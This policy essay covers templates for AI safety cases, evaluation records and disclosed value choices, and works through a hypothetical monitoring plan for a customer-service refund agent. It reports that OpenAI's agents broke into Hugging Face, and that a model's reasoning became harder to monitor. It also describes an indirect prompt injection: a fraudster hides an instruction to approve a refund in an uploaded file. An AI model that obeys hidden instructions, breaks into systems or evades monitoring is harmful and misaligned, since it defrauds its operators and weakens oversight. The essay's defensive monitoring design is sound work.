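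*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a library of reusable templates for recurring problems. One problem is that many companies build products on another company's model, which the supplier may change without notice. An aircraft's safety case can remain valid until the next design change, but one for such an AI product could suddenly become outdated without its owner knowing. Lee and colleagues want safety cases to draw on current monitoring data, so that a change in the results prompts a review. They also point out that organisations use terms such as "robustness claim" differently, which makes even well-structured safety cases hard to compare.

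### Machine-readable records and disclosed choices

*Evaluation Cards* applies a fixed structure to test results. It replaces the usual combination of model, test name and score with a path through up to five levels. For example, the path identifies GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" as its accuracy on the advanced section of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Developers don't have to fill in another form, because software collects the records from existing sources and then flags missing settings, thin documentation, who reported the result, and differences between reported scores.

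The cards show which fields are empty but include no grades. The researchers applied the system to more than 100,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

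The median test had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled. Its makers had probably published more than this suggests, because the software had a matching card with background information for only 211 of the 635 tests. In interviews, participants liked having the information in one place, but that is weak evidence that the cards improve decisions. The format covers results on existing tests, so it is better suited to the fixed part of a safety document than to describing a new danger.

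Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers present many of the value judgements behind their results as if they were technical details. One example is how to count refusals in tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI counted them as successes for GPT-6 Astra, assuming the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice, but a developer could also exclude refusals or count them as failures. Suppose a model answers 72 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and refuses 10. Its score is 72% if refusals count as failures, 80% if the developer excludes them and 82% if they count as successes.

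Martino Lena wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points in a model's life at which developers make such choices. Developers would have to disclose what they chose at each point and why, but the AI Office would not prescribe the choices. It could then identify outliers and challenge them. Lena also gives the example of OpenAI's decision to release Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Better tests can't settle how much loss of oversight is acceptable, so a regulator needs to know who decided and on what grounds.

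This list would be a template suited to decisions that every developer faces. Its weakness is that the proposal sets no standard for an adequate justification, so a developer could give a bland reason for each decision. Even then, knowing that one developer counts refusals as successes and another excludes them would help readers compare their scores.

### A monitoring plan for a refund agent

A hypothetical example shows how the fixed and open parts of a monitoring plan can work together. An online shop uses an AI customer-service agent that can issue refunds and handles 200,000 conversations a month. The regulator's template requires the shop to check at least 2,000 random conversations a month for wrongful refunds (those the shop's policy does not allow). Staff check 2,000 conversations and find no wrongful refunds.

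The true rate could still be above zero. If a share *p* of all conversations end in a wrongful refund, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For a sample of 2,000, solving (1 − *p*)^2,000 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.15%. For large samples with no failures, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

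A rate of 0.15% would mean about 300 wrongful refunds a month. To lower the bound to 30 a month, staff would have to read 20,000 conversations without finding one. The calculation also assumes that they recognise every wrongful refund they see. If they miss a fifth, the monthly bound rises from 300 to about 375.

The shop has to use the open section to name risks that the fixed fields don't cover. Its agent reads receipts and photographs that customers upload, so a fraudster could upload a file containing a hidden instruction to approve a full refund, for example in white text on a white background. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, which the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists among the security risks that distinguish AI from other software.

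The random check is a poor way to find such attacks. The sample covers 1% of conversations, so if 50 attacks succeed in a month, there is a 61% chance (0.99^50) that it contains none of them. Even if it contains one, a reviewer who can't see the hidden text may think the refund was legitimate. The shop therefore adds a separate check.

| Part | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Version | Agent 4.2, on the supplier's model of 3 May |
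| Fixed | Wrongful refunds | None in 2,000 random conversations; upper bound 0.15%, or about 300 a month |
| Fixed | Results by language | Blank, because the agent did not record languages before 1 June; first figures due on 1 September |
| Open | Further risk | Instructions hidden in customers' files |
| Open | Targeted check | Software extracts the text of every file and flags instructions to the agent, and staff review every flagged conversation. Each week, staff also try 300 test files on a copy of the agent that can't pay out money |
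| Open | Alert threshold | One real refund after a hidden instruction, or one test file that succeeds |
| Open | Response | The manager on duty stops automatic refunds in conversations with files within an hour |

The threshold is strict because a fraudster who finds a working method can repeat it or sell it, whereas an ordinary mistake usually costs the shop one refund. The weekly tests matter because the supplier may change its model. If none of the 300 files succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% for the success rate, but only for attacks like those in the test files, so staff need to keep adding new files.

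Without the fixed part, the shop could write a convincing page about hidden instructions and add that staff regularly review conversations and have found no wrongful refunds. If staff had read only 50 conversations, the true rate could be almost 6%, or nearly 12,000 wrongful refunds a month, without the regulator knowing. The regulator also couldn't compare the shop with a competitor whose staff found six wrongful refunds in 2,000 conversations. The regulator might never learn about ordinary errors, such as misreading the returns policy, which could cost far more than the attacks.

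Without the open part, the regulator would see a completed form showing no wrongful refunds and would probably focus on a company with worse figures. It would have no reason to ask about uploaded files, and it couldn't warn other shops whose agents read them.

### The burden on small firms and readers

Adding an open section to a form means more work, which is hardest on small companies. At a minute per conversation, the refund check takes about 33 hours a month. That is manageable for a shop with 200,000 monthly conversations but a heavy load for one with 5,000. The template could keep the question and reduce the sample. If the smaller shop reads 500 conversations and finds no wrongful refunds, the upper bound on its wrongful refund rate is 0.6%, or only 30 a month.

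Regulators have tried both exemptions and lighter requirements for smaller developers. California's SB 53 exempts them from most of its duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that this creates a "regulatory cliff", which could tempt companies to stay just below the thresholds. The EU's code lets small firms give less detail in their model reports. The EU's form for training data requires most developers to list the top 10% of the internet domains they collected data from, while small ones list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Asking everyone the same questions but accepting shorter answers from small developers seems better, because it reduces the cliff and still lets readers see what is missing.

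Readers also have to cope with longer documents. The EU's code lets developers refer to information they have already given the AI Office instead of repeating it. *Evaluation Cards* offers two views of the same record, a plain-language summary and a detailed version for researchers. A summary saves most readers time, but somebody still has to read the full document, whatever its format.

### Boilerplate in open sections

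Open sections can easily fill with standard warnings, as has happened with American companies' risk factors. Examples can make this worse. METR put its example safety framework in the public domain, with sample wording and blanks for the developer to fill in. This could save a new company weeks of work, but a careless one could insert its name and change little else, much as the oil companies did with their contractor's plan.

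One remedy is to require a check, an alert threshold and a responsible person for each risk in the open section, as in the refund plan. This would rule out statements like "We take security seriously", which have no alert threshold. But it could lead a provider to leave out a serious risk that it doesn't know how to measure. The template should therefore accept "we have no check for this yet" if the provider gives a reason and a date to review the problem.

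Someone with relevant knowledge also has to read the answers. At BMJ Open, an expert's specific requests worked where the authors' own checklists had not. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a similar division of work in SB 53. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate and assess. Until it does, expert checking can only partly address the problem of boilerplate.

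### Keeping a template up to date

The safety-case template by Goemans and colleagues shows how quickly a fixed structure can become outdated. In 2024 they chose an argument from inability because it was the simplest and developers largely relied on it. By July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so a developer of such models could no longer honestly argue that the models lack dangerous hacking skills. It would have to argue that its safeguards prevent attacks or that the models can be trusted not to attempt them. The notation of claims, arguments and evidence would still work, but most of the steps in the argument would change.

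Review dates are the usual remedy. Under the EU's code, developers must reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. They must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. A fixed interval can produce unnecessary paperwork, so the code waives the six-month update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed.

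These dates keep the developer's answers current, but the questions can still become outdated. A regulator could use answers in the open sections to revise the standard questions. If several shops report attacks that use instructions hidden in files, the next version of the template could include a standard question about them, leaving the open section for newer risks. McCaslin and colleagues called their checklist version 1 because they expected to revise it.

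Frequent revisions make it harder to compare documents over time, as happened with the transparency index. A regulator could avoid much of this by not changing a few core measures for several years, such as the rate of wrongful refunds. When it has to change one, it could ask providers to report both the old and the new measure for a year.
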